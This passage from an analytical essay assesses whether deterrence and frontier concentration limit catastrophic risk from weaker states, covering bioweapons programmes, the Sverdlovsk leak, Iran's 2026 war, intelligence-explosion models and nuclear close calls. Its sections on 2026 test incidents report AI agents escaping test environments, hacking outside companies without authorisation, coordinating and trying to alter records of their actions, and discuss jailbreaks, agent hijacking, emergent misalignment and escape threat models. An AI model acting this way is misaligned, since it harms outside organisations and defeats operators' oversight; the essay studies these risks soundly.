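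But a ruler can't count on victims to wait for proof. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that Iraq turned out not to have. After an attack that killed millions, a government might act on much weaker evidence than a court would need. This strengthens deterrence, but it also means a state could suffer retaliation for an attack it did not carry out, or two nuclear powers could go to war over a natural outbreak.

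### Whether retaliation would end the regime

Russia and North Korea have nuclear weapons, which Saddam lacked, so anyone who tried to overthrow their governments would risk nuclear war. Their rulers might therefore expect to stay in power after carrying out an attack, even if everyone knew they were responsible. Few would count on that after an attack that killed millions, but retaliation for smaller attacks has been mild.

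The March 2026 assessment by American intelligence agencies, excerpted in the National Institute for Public Policy's *Documentation* (2026), reports that Russia's intelligence services have used Novichok nerve agents in two assassination attempts since 2018. Its army has used chemicals in thousands of attacks on Ukrainian forces since 2022. Western governments responded mainly with sanctions and expulsions, which did not threaten Vladimir Putin's hold on power. Still, the agencies expect Russia to keep respecting the norm against large-scale use of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, unless its war in Ukraine changes significantly. Russian behaviour therefore fits a version of the premise in which deterrence prevents the largest attacks but not the many smaller ones.

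A state might also threaten a catastrophe to get something it wants. It then has to identify itself, so its opponents know who is responsible. States have made nuclear threats of this kind before, as Russia has over Ukraine. A threat to release a pathogen would be harder to use, because proving that the weapon exists gives others time to prepare treatments or to strike first. The danger is that a confrontation escalates beyond either side's control. Schelling wrote about threats that "leave something to chance", in which neither side intends the disaster but both let the risk of it grow until one gives in.

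### Rulers with little left to lose

Deterrence is much weaker when a ruler expects to fall anyway. A leader who will lose office after a defeat has little reason to fear a worse one, so a reckless move with a small chance of success can be worthwhile for the leader even if it is terrible for the country. George Downs and David Rocke called this gambling for resurrection in a 1994 article on why leaders prolong losing wars.

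Suppose that a ruler has a 10% chance of surviving if he does not attack and a 40% chance if he attacks and goes unpunished. The right-hand side of the earlier formula is now 75%, so the threat of fatal retaliation deters him only if *ar* is at least 75%. If the victims have an 80% chance of identifying the attacker and a 90% chance of then ending the regime, *ar* is 72%, and attacking raises the ruler's chance of survival from 10% to 11.2%. The same threat would easily deter the secure ruler.

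Mass killing rarely offers a desperate ruler a good chance of rescue. A pandemic takes weeks to spread, so it would not stop an army already close to the capital, and it would give the attackers another reason to remove the regime. If starting one did not improve the ruler's chances at all, a ruler who wanted only to survive would never do it. But a falling regime might still threaten to release a pathogen to force a ceasefire and then lose control of events, or its leader might want revenge even with no chance of survival.

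Deterrence is most likely to fail in wars for regime change, because leaders can no longer count on being rewarded for restraint. *Iraq versus the United States* gives a partial example from 2003, when Saddam conceded most American demands but chose to fight once it was clear that Washington would accept only his removal. The example is partial because he had no usable arsenal by then, so nobody knows what he would have done with one.

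### Rulers who misjudge

The theory also assumes that rulers judge the risks reasonably well. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), the political scientist Jessica Weeks compared personalist dictatorships, which one person dominates, with those in which a party elite can punish the leader. Personalist rulers started more international conflicts, lost more of the wars they started, and were less likely to lose office after a defeat. Weeks suggests that they face fewer consequences at home and that their subordinates are afraid to bring them bad news.

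Saddam fits this description. According to the CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), he dominated his government so completely that its strategic intent was his alone. Kim Jong Un and Vladimir Putin also face few checks from colleagues. But a ruler who starts unwise conventional wars does not necessarily underestimate nuclear retaliation, which is much easier to understand than the likely course of an invasion. Stalin and Mao were personalist rulers with nuclear weapons, and neither used them.

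Scientists, officers and technicians would also have to carry out an order to cause a catastrophe, and any of them might delay or refuse. AI could weaken that check by letting a programme run with fewer people, though biological work still needs people in laboratories.

### Proxies and criminals

Retaliation deters a government only from acts it can control, and Iran's control over its allied groups is uncertain. INSS (2025), an Israeli research institute, describes how the Lebanese movement Hezbollah and other allies refused to join Iran's war with Israel in June 2025. In the 2026 war, however, some Iraqi militias answered Iran's call to attack American bases. Groups that can refuse Iran's orders can presumably also attack without them.

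A government can lose power because of an attack it did not order. The Taliban sheltered al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, and within three months of the attacks of 11 September 2001 an American-led campaign had driven the Taliban from power. That example should make other governments more careful about the groups they shelter. But it also shows that the threat of retaliation doesn't always deter a host, especially one that doesn't know what a group is planning.

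Criminals are harder still to deter through their governments. A state may tolerate gangs that steal money abroad, as Russia has done for years, without knowing which of them has started using AI for something worse. The Biological Weapons Convention binds states, and a 2004 UN resolution requires them to keep such weapons from private groups, but enforcement depends on each government's competence and interest.

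### The Soviet programme and Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention in 1975 and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history, employing tens of thousands of people. American missiles could have destroyed the country at any time during those years. That threat may be one reason Soviet leaders never used these weapons in a war with the West, but it did not stop them from building them. The leadership of the 1970s governed through the kind of party elite that Weeks finds relatively cautious, not as reckless personalist rulers.

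In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk. Ken Alibek, a former senior scientist in the programme, later wrote that a worker had removed a clogged filter and the next shift had started the machinery without replacing it. Matthew Meselson and colleagues investigated the outbreak after the Soviet Union collapsed and published their results in *Science* in 1994. They counted at least 66 deaths and found that most victims had been in a narrow strip extending about four kilometres downwind of the plant on the day of the leak. Farm animals died up to 50 kilometres away in the same direction. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted only in 1992 that the military was responsible.

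The deaths numbered in the dozens because anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person. The same programme also produced smallpox virus, which does spread between people. If that virus had escaped, it could have killed millions without anyone choosing to attack, and no threat of retaliation would have prevented it. Fear of punishment can make a leak worse, because a government that expects blame has a reason to hide an outbreak when other countries most need to know about it.

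A recent death in Siberia shows how little outsiders might learn about a laboratory accident today. A 28-year-old researcher at the anti-plague institute in Irkutsk died in early October 2026. Meduza's *A 28-year-old plague researcher died in Russia* (2026) reports that the authorities isolated about 200 of her contacts, and that pro-government outlets published claims of pneumonic plague and then deleted them. Officials denied that plague was involved and blamed pneumonia of unknown cause. *Russia says lab worker didn't die of plague* (Young, 2026) reports that the World Health Organization was still seeking answers when Russia announced that it had ended all monitoring and found no dangerous infections. Young also found that a researcher from the institute with the same surname and initial had co-written a paper on the plague bacterium earlier that year. The Moscow Times' *Russia Says Checks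 Following Siberian Plague Lab Death Are Complete* (2026) describes the announcement as a sign that Moscow wanted to close the matter. The cause of death is unknown, and there may have been no accident. But if there had been one, foreign governments would have learned about it mainly from local journalists.

Accidents also limit how much deterrence can reduce the total risk. Suppose a state has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, half from deliberate attack and half from accidents. If deterrence prevents nine in ten deliberate attacks, the chance falls only to 0.055%, and even perfect deterrence could not reduce it below 0.05%.

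### Present biological weapons programmes

The US government believes that two of the three revisionist states currently have offensive biological weapons programmes. Its most detailed public account is the annual arms-control compliance report. The law requires a new edition by 15 April each year, as PolicyRisk's *Annual Report to Congress* explains, but the latest public edition appears to be the one from April 2025, which covers 2024.

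In that edition, the State Department (2025) concludes that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme and can now produce and deploy biological weapons for a range of military purposes. Russia is renovating a military institute at Sergiyev Posad where Soviet scientists turned viruses into weapons. North Korea has a dedicated national programme, can genetically engineer organisms, and could probably deliver biological agents covertly with sprayers or poison pens. The finding on Iran is weaker. The department believes Iran still intends to research biological agents for offensive purposes and could turn civilian work to that end. It does not know whether Iran's leaders have ordered anyone to keep that option open.

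The list also includes China, with concerns about its military research on toxins and doubts about whether it eliminated an older programme. The State Department also thinks China could probably use publicly available AI tools to advance work relevant to biological weapons. Concern about biological weapons is therefore not limited to states behind the AI frontier.

The public version contains little of the evidence behind these findings. *The State Department's Compliance Report Plays the Blame Game*, from the Federation of American Scientists, criticised an earlier edition for this omission. The findings on Russia and North Korea are firm and consistent with both countries' known history, but outsiders can't check them.

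The kind of weapon matters most for catastrophic risk. American intelligence agencies think most states with chemical or biological programmes developed them for tactical uses such as targeted killings, which would not kill millions. But they also report that North Korea is still pursuing pathogens that cause highly infectious or contagious diseases. Such pathogens could leak even if the government never intended to use them.

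### Iran in the 2026 war

Iran has faced the situation in which deterrence should be weakest. The United States and Israel began a war against it on 28 February 2026, and both declared regime change a goal. They killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and more than 250 other senior figures.

Iran had answered earlier attacks cautiously. After American bombers dropped fourteen bombs on its nuclear sites in June 2025, it fired fourteen missiles at an American base in Qatar and played down the damage from the American strike, according to the Washington Institute's *Iran's Retaliation*. Chatham House's *The wishful thinking behind the war with Iran* (2026) interprets this restraint as Iran holding back stronger options while it studied enemy missile defences.

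In 2026 Iran used many of those options. RUSI's *The Real Test for Iran Comes After the War* describes a phased escalation in which Iran first attacked targets across the Gulf and then disrupted the world economy by effectively closing the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian missiles and drones hit civilian as well as military targets. The leadership may not have chosen some of these targets, since *Iran's high-risk war strategy seems to centre on endurance and deterrence* mentions reports that local commanders were selecting targets themselves.

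Iran had not carried out terrorist attacks abroad as of 12 April, according to Daniel Byman's *Why Didn't Iran Use Terrorism?* (CSIS, 2026). There are no public reports that it used chemical or biological agents, though American agencies believed before the war that it was violating the chemical weapons ban. It had no nuclear weapon to use or withhold. In late April the United States was still demanding that it give up an 11-ton stockpile of enriched uranium, according to Russia Matters' *Russia in Review, April 24–May 1, 2026* (2026).

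Byman offers five possible reasons for the absence of terrorism. Iran's networks may have been too badly disrupted to act. Its leaders may have feared heavier bombing, such as the attacks on power plants that Donald Trump was threatening. They may have expected terrorism to unite public opinion against them in countries where the war was unpopular. They may be planning revenge for later. Or they may have decided that missiles and the closed strait were working well enough. Only the second is strictly deterrence by retaliation. Each would have produced the same restraint, so we can't tell from the restraint alone which applied.

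The same problem is worse for biological weapons. If Iran had no usable pathogen, its failure to release one reveals nothing about its willingness.

The war does support the first step of the argument, because Iran's rulers acted deliberately to survive. Chatham House's *The contest of will between Trump and Iran* (2026) describes regime survival as their top priority and their strategy as making the war more politically damaging for Trump, since they could not win militarily. They accepted a ceasefire in April. Small Wars Journal (2026) attributes this to the growing risk that the United States and its allies would escalate decisively, while an analysis in War on the Rocks holds that Iran negotiated with more leverage than it had before the war. On either account, the regime could survive without killing millions, so it never reached the point at which Downs and Rocke would expect a desperate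 gamble.

However, fear of retaliation did not keep Iran from attacking its neighbours, and its restraint may be declining. Russia Matters' *Russia Analytical Report, April 20–27, 2026* (2026) reports that William Burns, a former CIA director, called the regime "battered but intact" and more hard-line. Dialogue Initiatives' *The Limits of Coercion* reports that Iran struck Israel again in June after an operation in Lebanon, and describes a shift from symbolic retaliation towards attacks meant to cause real damage.

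### Where deterrence works and where it fails

| Scenario | Effect of deterrence | Main reason | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate attack by a secure ruler | Works | Even a small risk of fatal retaliation outweighs the gain | Russia's avoidance of large-scale chemical or nuclear use |
| Coercive threat | Weakens | The state must identify itself, but its own nuclear weapons may protect it, and the crisis may escalate by accident | Russia's nuclear threats over Ukraine |
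| Last-resort use | Weakens, and may fail | The regime expects to fall anyway | None; Iraq in 1991 and Iran in 2026 both stopped short of it |
| Leak | Fails | Nobody decides to attack, and fear of blame encourages secrecy | Sverdlovsk, 1979 |
| Use by a proxy or sheltered group | Weakens, and may fail | The host may not know of the attack or be able to stop it | Al-Qaeda in Afghanistan, 2001 |

The fourth premise is therefore strongest for the attack people usually imagine, in which a stable government decides to kill millions. Deterrence restrains Russia and North Korea in ordinary years, and probably Iran. But it depends partly on what the frontier states do, because a ruler who had been easy to deter could become hard to deter if the United States or China tried to overthrow his weaker government.

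Laboratory leaks don't depend on a government's intentions, so the risk extends to friendly mid-tier states such as Japan and France, which nobody needs to deter from starting a pandemic. If AI helps their scientists make more dangerous viruses for vaccine research, a virus that escaped from one of their laboratories could spread as far as one from a Russian laboratory, though Japan or France would probably report the leak sooner.

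## Whether loss of control can start only at the frontier

Threats of retaliation would not prevent an AI system from escaping its operators any more than they prevented the leak at Sverdlovsk. According to the fifth premise, we still needn't worry about mid-tier states, because only the most capable systems could escape and these states don't build them.

### Why the leaders would get there first

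To escape for good, a system would have to get out of the computers it runs on, find other computers to run on, avoid detection and keep going when people tried to shut it down. A more capable system would find each of these easier. American and Chinese companies reach each level of capability first, so if some level is enough for a system to do all four, one of their systems will probably be the first to reach it.

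These companies are also handing their research over to AI, which creates another risk. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) warn in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that people who do less of the research lose the chance and the expertise to notice problems. A system with aims its developers did not intend could then tamper with the training of its successors. Their co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, a co-founder of Anthropic, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. A state that only downloads finished models doesn't itself run the risk created by automating research.

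If AI speeds up AI research enough, the leader might also determine the outcome before anyone else catches up, as in Amadori and colleagues' model. The leader either loses control of its system, which nobody can then stop, or keeps control and can stop everyone else.

### How AI could speed up its own development

Leading AI companies employ thousands of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI can do expert-level research at today's running costs, one leading developer's existing chips could support the equivalent of millions of top researchers. That workforce would find better algorithms, which would make the next systems more capable and reduce the computing power they need, so the same chips would support an even larger workforce. New chips take years to arrive, but a developer can use better software almost immediately. An intelligence explosion is an acceleration of this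 kind that compresses years of progress into months or less.

Whether progress accelerates depends on whether the workforce grows faster than new ideas get harder to find. Economists measure this with a quantity called *r*, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles once. In the simplest model, after full automation, research effort grows in proportion to efficiency, and each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace of progress by

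2^(1 − 1/r)

Suppose the first doubling takes four months. If *r* is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer than the last, so the fifth takes eight months. If *r* is 1.2, the fifth takes two and a half months, and if *r* is 1.9, it takes about one month.

Those last two values are the lowest and highest central estimates that Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill found for three subfields of AI research. Chan and colleagues calculate that if *r* stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed progress, AI research would advance ten times as fast within about a year and a half. The estimates come from limited data, and the calculation starts from full automation, which no company has achieved.

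A shortage of chips might prevent an intelligence explosion, because researchers need chips for experiments. Whitfill and Wu tested this in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In their baseline model, extra research labour can substitute for scarce compute well enough for an explosion to be possible. In another model, experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs, and labour can't make up for the shortage. Nobody knows which model is more accurate. Chan and colleagues point out that small experiments may reveal little about what works at the frontier, but that researchers already extrapolate from very small scales with some success.

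Other obstacles don't depend on chips. A long training run can take three months or more however clever the researchers are. AI can check a mathematical proof or test a program within seconds, but in biology it may have to wait for slow and expensive experiments. A few tasks that are hard to automate could also hold up the rest.

According to Tadepalli, the loop needs both capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and efficiency (the research output per unit of compute on those tasks). Greater capability alone doesn't sustain the loop, because it spreads the same chips over more tasks. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of Tadepalli's simulated cases, so it is the more likely bottleneck.

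This supports the fifth premise for mid-tier states, because a stolen model would not give them the chips to run an equally large research programme. For every million automated researchers that OpenAI could have run on its chips at the end of 2025, the chips in the Indian shipment to Russia could have run about 4,700. That might match the number of human researchers at a leading company, but running them all would leave no chips for experiments.

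### How far the acceleration has gone

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gives success rates for the company's AI agents on tasks that its researchers assign them. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without human help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

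An earlier instalment, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), reported that by mid-August the agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day worked by a person. This figure counts running time, regardless of how useful the work was. People still chose the research priorities and had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its engineers were each producing eight times as many lines of code a day, but added that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

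How fast the models themselves improve is a better measure. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI and found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

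The estimate could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts the finding but notes that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump, at Mythos Preview, with no lasting change of pace. The evidence for a sustained acceleration depends on unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers, so outsiders can't check it.

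Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that influential forecasts greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. An extrapolation from benchmarks implies that in September 2026 the best models could complete 26.7-hour tasks with 80% reliability. Naam derives a length of about twelve minutes from OpenAI's internal data and about nine minutes for Google, so the extrapolated length is 133 and 177 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap may arise because researchers sometimes give agents tasks that nobody could complete.

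Naam's figures and METR's are compatible, because an agent that fails often can still save a researcher a lot of time if its failures are easy to spot and trying again takes little effort. But research that needs this much supervision is far from the full automation that forecasts of explosive progress depend on.

### Whether the leaders are pulling away

When Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in November 2026, it was only two months behind the best public models in general ability. If AI were already helping only the leaders, open-weight models should have fallen further behind. Epoch AI estimated that the best of them were three months behind in October 2025. If they had kept their old pace for the next year while the leader doubled its own, they would have ended up about seven and a half months behind. If the leader had sped up only 1.4-fold, they would have been about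 five and a half months behind.

The best followers have therefore probably sped up too, by using AI in their own research, copying the leaders or both. The comparison isn't exact, because the estimates use different benchmarks, and METR counted unreleased models while Raschka's figure for Kimi did not. The leaders may also be further ahead in dangerous abilities than in general ones. Still, Chinese companies have kept up so far despite the feedback loop, and as long as they publish their weights, nobody else is far behind either.

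### Why a safe first system may not be enough

Even if a leading company builds the first system capable of escaping and keeps it under control, the next company or government to build one has to solve the same problem, perhaps with a smaller safety team and no outside reviewers. If ten later developers each had a 2% chance of losing control, the chance that at least one did would be 18%, by the formula for many holders.

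A copy of a safe system may not stay safe, because its new owner can retrain it, give it different aims or run it without monitoring. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the kind of behaviour that led to several incidents in 2026, but someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without those monitors.

Retraining can also change a model in ways its new owner didn't intend. Betley and colleagues showed in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that training GPT-4o to write insecure code and not tell the user also made it give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. A military laboratory that retrained a downloaded model for sabotage could cause a similar change by accident in a much more capable system.

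The first safe system protects the world from later ones only if somebody uses it for that purpose. Its owner could stop other projects by force, persuade governments to accept limits, or build defences that would contain an escaped system. If a company built a safe superintelligence and sold it only for office work, the next developer's system would be as dangerous as before.

Containing a later escape might be much easier than containing the first. A system that escaped from a mid-tier state's 1,000 chips would face defenders with better models and far more compute. If it spread by hacking, the defenders might already have fixed the flaws it needed. But if it helped someone release a pathogen, defenders with better AI might still not save the victims in time.

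### Two worlds

The disagreement about the fifth premise is largely about whether the first system to pass the danger level settles the outcome for all later ones. It would do so if it either escaped for good or let its owner prevent every later escape. If it does neither, and the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, every later developer who reaches that level faces the same risk of losing control.

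| | The first system decides everything | Danger attaches to a fixed level |
|---|---|---|
| Where an escape could start | Almost certainly in the United States or China | Anywhere that has a capable enough system |
| Effect of falling training costs | Small, if the outcome comes first | More possible sources of an escape every year |
| Effect of stolen or published weights | Could bring another developer into the race | Give more people a system they could lose control of |
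| What a mid-tier state can change | How fast and how carefully the leaders proceed | That, and whether its own systems escape |

If loss of control can start only at the frontier, mid-tier states are marginal as places where an escape could start. They could still affect the outcome by withholding chip equipment, attacking data centres or helping to verify an agreement between the leaders. If loss of control can start with any system that is dangerous enough, mid-tier states are marginal only until they get such a system, and better safety work in Britain, Russia or North Korea would reduce the total risk directly.

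Which world we are in depends partly on how much the leader can do before the next developer passes the danger level. Suppose the leader's system is already at the danger level when the leader begins to progress ten times as fast, while the follower is six months behind and keeps to today's pace. When the follower reaches the danger level six months later, the leader has made five years' worth of progress at today's pace, which might be enough to decide the outcome.

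If the danger level is five years of ordinary progress further on, the leader reaches it in six months and the follower in five and a half years. That favours the first world even more strongly, unless somebody copies the leader's system in the meantime. Without any acceleration, the leader is only six months ahead when the follower reaches the danger level. So far, no developer has been able to stop its rivals with a lead of six months of ordinary progress, so slow progress would make the second world much more likely.

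Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, but also that the spread of capabilities could help preserve the checks states place on each other. They add that AI may become superhuman in a few fields, such as hacking and mathematics, long before it is superhuman in general. In that case the leader could have a dangerous system without being able to stop everyone else's.

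### The 2026 test incidents

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. According to Chan and colleagues, about 1,200 agents that were meant to work separately had coordinated, gained unauthorised internet access and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They had also tried to alter the records of their actions.

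Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models had entered three outside organisations' systems during hacking tests. The company found a fourth case in August. An outside partner had built the tests and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no internet access. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the targets were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no coordination between models and no attempt to hide evidence.

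Meta confirmed a similar case, as CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026). The Indian Express reported in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) that Google's models had entered three companies' systems.

None of these systems permanently escaped human control or killed anyone, but they acted against outsiders in ways their operators had not authorised. Chan and colleagues cite the OpenAI case as a warning of what more capable systems might do. All of the models came from leading American companies. Weaker models might have tried the same things and failed, so the incidents are some evidence that the danger rises with capability.

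Two details count against the premise. The first is that one of these incidents took place outside the two frontier states. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it. The testers had deliberately given the model internet access. Britain could not have built the model, but it could still temporarily lose control of what the model did.

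The second detail is that a comparable model became public within about five months. The earliest of Anthropic's four cases, in January 2026, involved an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.6. By June, anyone could download GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged similar to the finished Opus 4.6 at hacking. A mid-tier state could then run a model able to cause this kind of incident, and could make the same mistake when setting up a test.

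A model that can break into a system won't necessarily do so unprompted, though. In a simulation based on the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic thinks changes in training may explain part of the improvement, but warns that simulation results may not carry over to the real world. If training does make this much difference, the risk from a later developer will depend heavily on how good its safety work is.

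### Safety work at leading and following developers

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies in its *AI Safety Index*. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The American companies xAI and Meta and the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba all got a D or D−. The grades are a year old, and the institute favours strict regulation, so its standards are demanding. But the three leading companies scored higher than all the others, both American and Chinese.

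More recent tests show a similar gap between Z.ai and the leaders. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2 offensive hacking tasks and biology tasks that have both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the model refused none of them, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. CAISI noted that the company reported no test results for its safeguards or for the model's resistance to hijacking.

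GLM-5.2 did better in CAISI's own tests, where it refused most openly malicious requests. It also resisted every publicly known hijacking attack that CAISI tried. These attacks hide instructions in an email, calendar entry or document to redirect an agent. Under CAISI's own, more persistent attacks, it held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as American closed ones. Closed models are not reliably safe either. The Next Web reports that the nonprofit FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

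Most of these tests measure whether a model will help a malicious user, not whether it will escape. A model that refuses every question about pathogens could still act recklessly on a task it accepts, as Anthropic's models did in 2026. Tests of hijacking are more relevant to loss of control, since a hijacked agent does things its operator didn't want.

Leading companies do let outsiders examine this risk. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, and found that the company's report did not adequately support it. Six months later, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

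OpenAI says it does not yet know how to reach fully self-improving AI safely. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for mandatory safety rules and a voluntary slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it tightened security restrictions on its Astra model. The following week, the computing power used for training and experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but about 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. A company can therefore cut back work on its most dangerous model without slowing its research as a whole by nearly as much.

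None of these ratings or reviews covers Russia's GigaChat or any Iranian or North Korean developer. Safety work in these three countries is probably weaker, because they have fewer AI specialists and more secrecy, and may want models for attacking others. Friendly mid-tier states could do much better. Britain's institute, for example, tests frontier models itself and publicly reported the incident that occurred during its testing.

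### Whether incidents cluster where disclosure does

The 2026 incidents may seem concentrated at leading American companies only because those companies look for incidents and publish them. The number of incidents a developer reports depends on how many tests it runs, how often a test goes wrong, how many failures it notices, and how many of those it discloses.

Suppose a leader runs a million tests, one in 100,000 goes wrong, and it notices and publishes 80% of the failures, so it reports eight incidents. A follower runs 10,000 tests, and one in 10,000 goes wrong. It notices a fifth of its failures and publishes half of those, so on average it reports a tenth of an incident. The leader reports 80 times as many incidents, even though each of the follower's tests is ten times as likely to go wrong. The leader also causes ten times as many incidents, because it runs 100 times as many tests.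 Correcting for disclosure would make the follower look much more careless, but the leader would still be the main source of incidents unless the follower ran many more tests.

Such failures are easy to miss, as Anthropic's search showed. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 records of tests in which it thought a model could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. That scan missed a set of tests that had also been connected to the internet, including the one from January, which the company found only while collecting records for METR. It then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. Its checks before release had not led it to expect behaviour this severe. Anthropic overlooked a break-in for about seven months despite its resources, so a company that keeps fewer records, or doesn't want to search them, might never find its own.

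The lack of incident reports from Chinese, Russian or Iranian developers is therefore very weak evidence that their models are under control. A military laboratory would have even less reason than a company to disclose an incident. Other countries might first learn that a North Korean system had escaped when they found it in their own networks.

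## The nuclear record of superpowers and later nuclear states

AI has too short a history to show whether leading or following states are more dangerous, but nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. Throughout that time, the United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) have owned most of them. If nearly all the nuclear danger has come from those two countries, that is some evidence that states far behind in AI are marginal to catastrophic risk too.

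### Who has the warheads

Nine countries together had about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 were in military stockpiles, and the rest were retired but still intact. *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), from the Swedish research institute SIPRI, puts the Russian and American share of stockpiled warheads at about 83%. These two countries also own nearly all of the 2,100 to 2,200 warheads ready to launch at short notice.

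*Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025, since updated) estimates that Russia has 4,400 stockpiled warheads, the United States 3,700, China 620, France 290, Britain 225, India 190, Pakistan 170, Israel 90 and North Korea about 60. North Korea therefore has 0.6% of the total, but that is a poor measure of its share of the danger, which also depends on how close it comes to using its weapons and how many people they would kill.

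### Close calls between the superpowers

*Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014) describes 13 occasions between 1962 and 2002 when a state came close to using nuclear weapons because of an error, a misunderstanding or an escalating conflict. Nine involved the United States, the Soviet Union or Russia.

One of the most dangerous nuclear incidents took place during the Cuban missile crisis. On 27 October 1962 the Soviet submarine B-59, which carried one nuclear torpedo, had to surface among American warships to charge its batteries. Planes flew 20 to 30 metres above it and fired past it. According to documents and recollections published by the National Security Archive (2022), an American research group, the captain thought that war had begun. He ordered a dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, but a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking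 the stairway. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, saw that the Americans were only signalling and calmed the captain, and the order never reached the torpedo officer.

Part of this account is second-hand. Arkhipov's only public statement avoided the question of the torpedo, and the shipmates who described the order had not been on the conning tower. But Lewis and Aghlani (2016) write in *12 Times We Came Close to Using Nuclear Weapons* that all four Soviet submarines sent to the area had authority to launch without asking Moscow, so there may have been no further check on a launch.

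Other close calls began with faulty warnings. On 9 November 1979 a training tape made American computers show a large Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of one. A faulty computer chip caused another false alarm seven months later. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles because sunlight reflected off clouds had triggered its sensors. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, doubted that a real attack would involve so few missiles and reported a malfunction.

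In January 1995 Russian radar operators mistook a Norwegian research rocket for a possible missile from an American submarine. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message had not reached them. Aides brought President Yeltsin the briefcase used to authorise a nuclear strike. The alarm ended when the rocket turned out to be heading away from Russia.

Chatham House (2022) acknowledges much debate about which incidents were actual close calls. The 1995 case was probably among the less dangerous, because relations between Moscow and Washington were good and Yeltsin had little reason to expect an attack. B-59 is more worrying, because its crew already believed they might be at war.

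### India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A year later they fought near Kargil, where Pakistani soldiers had secretly occupied mountain posts on the Indian side of the line dividing Kashmir. Roughly a thousand people died. Bruce Riedel, an adviser to President Clinton at the time, later wrote that American intelligence had seen Pakistan preparing its nuclear weapons for possible use. Pervez Musharraf, then Pakistan's army chief, denied it.

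In February 2019 a suicide bomber killed 40 Indian paramilitary police in Kashmir, and India responded by bombing a site near Balakot in Pakistan. Pakistan shot down an Indian jet the next day, captured the pilot and soon released him. Mike Pompeo, then the US Secretary of State, claimed in his memoirs that each side had believed the other was preparing nuclear weapons, but no public evidence confirms this.

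The latest crisis began in April 2025, when gunmen killed 26 people, mostly tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India attacked Pakistan on 7 May, and the two countries fought for four days. According to SIPRI, India hit air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles, though both sides took steps to avoid escalation.

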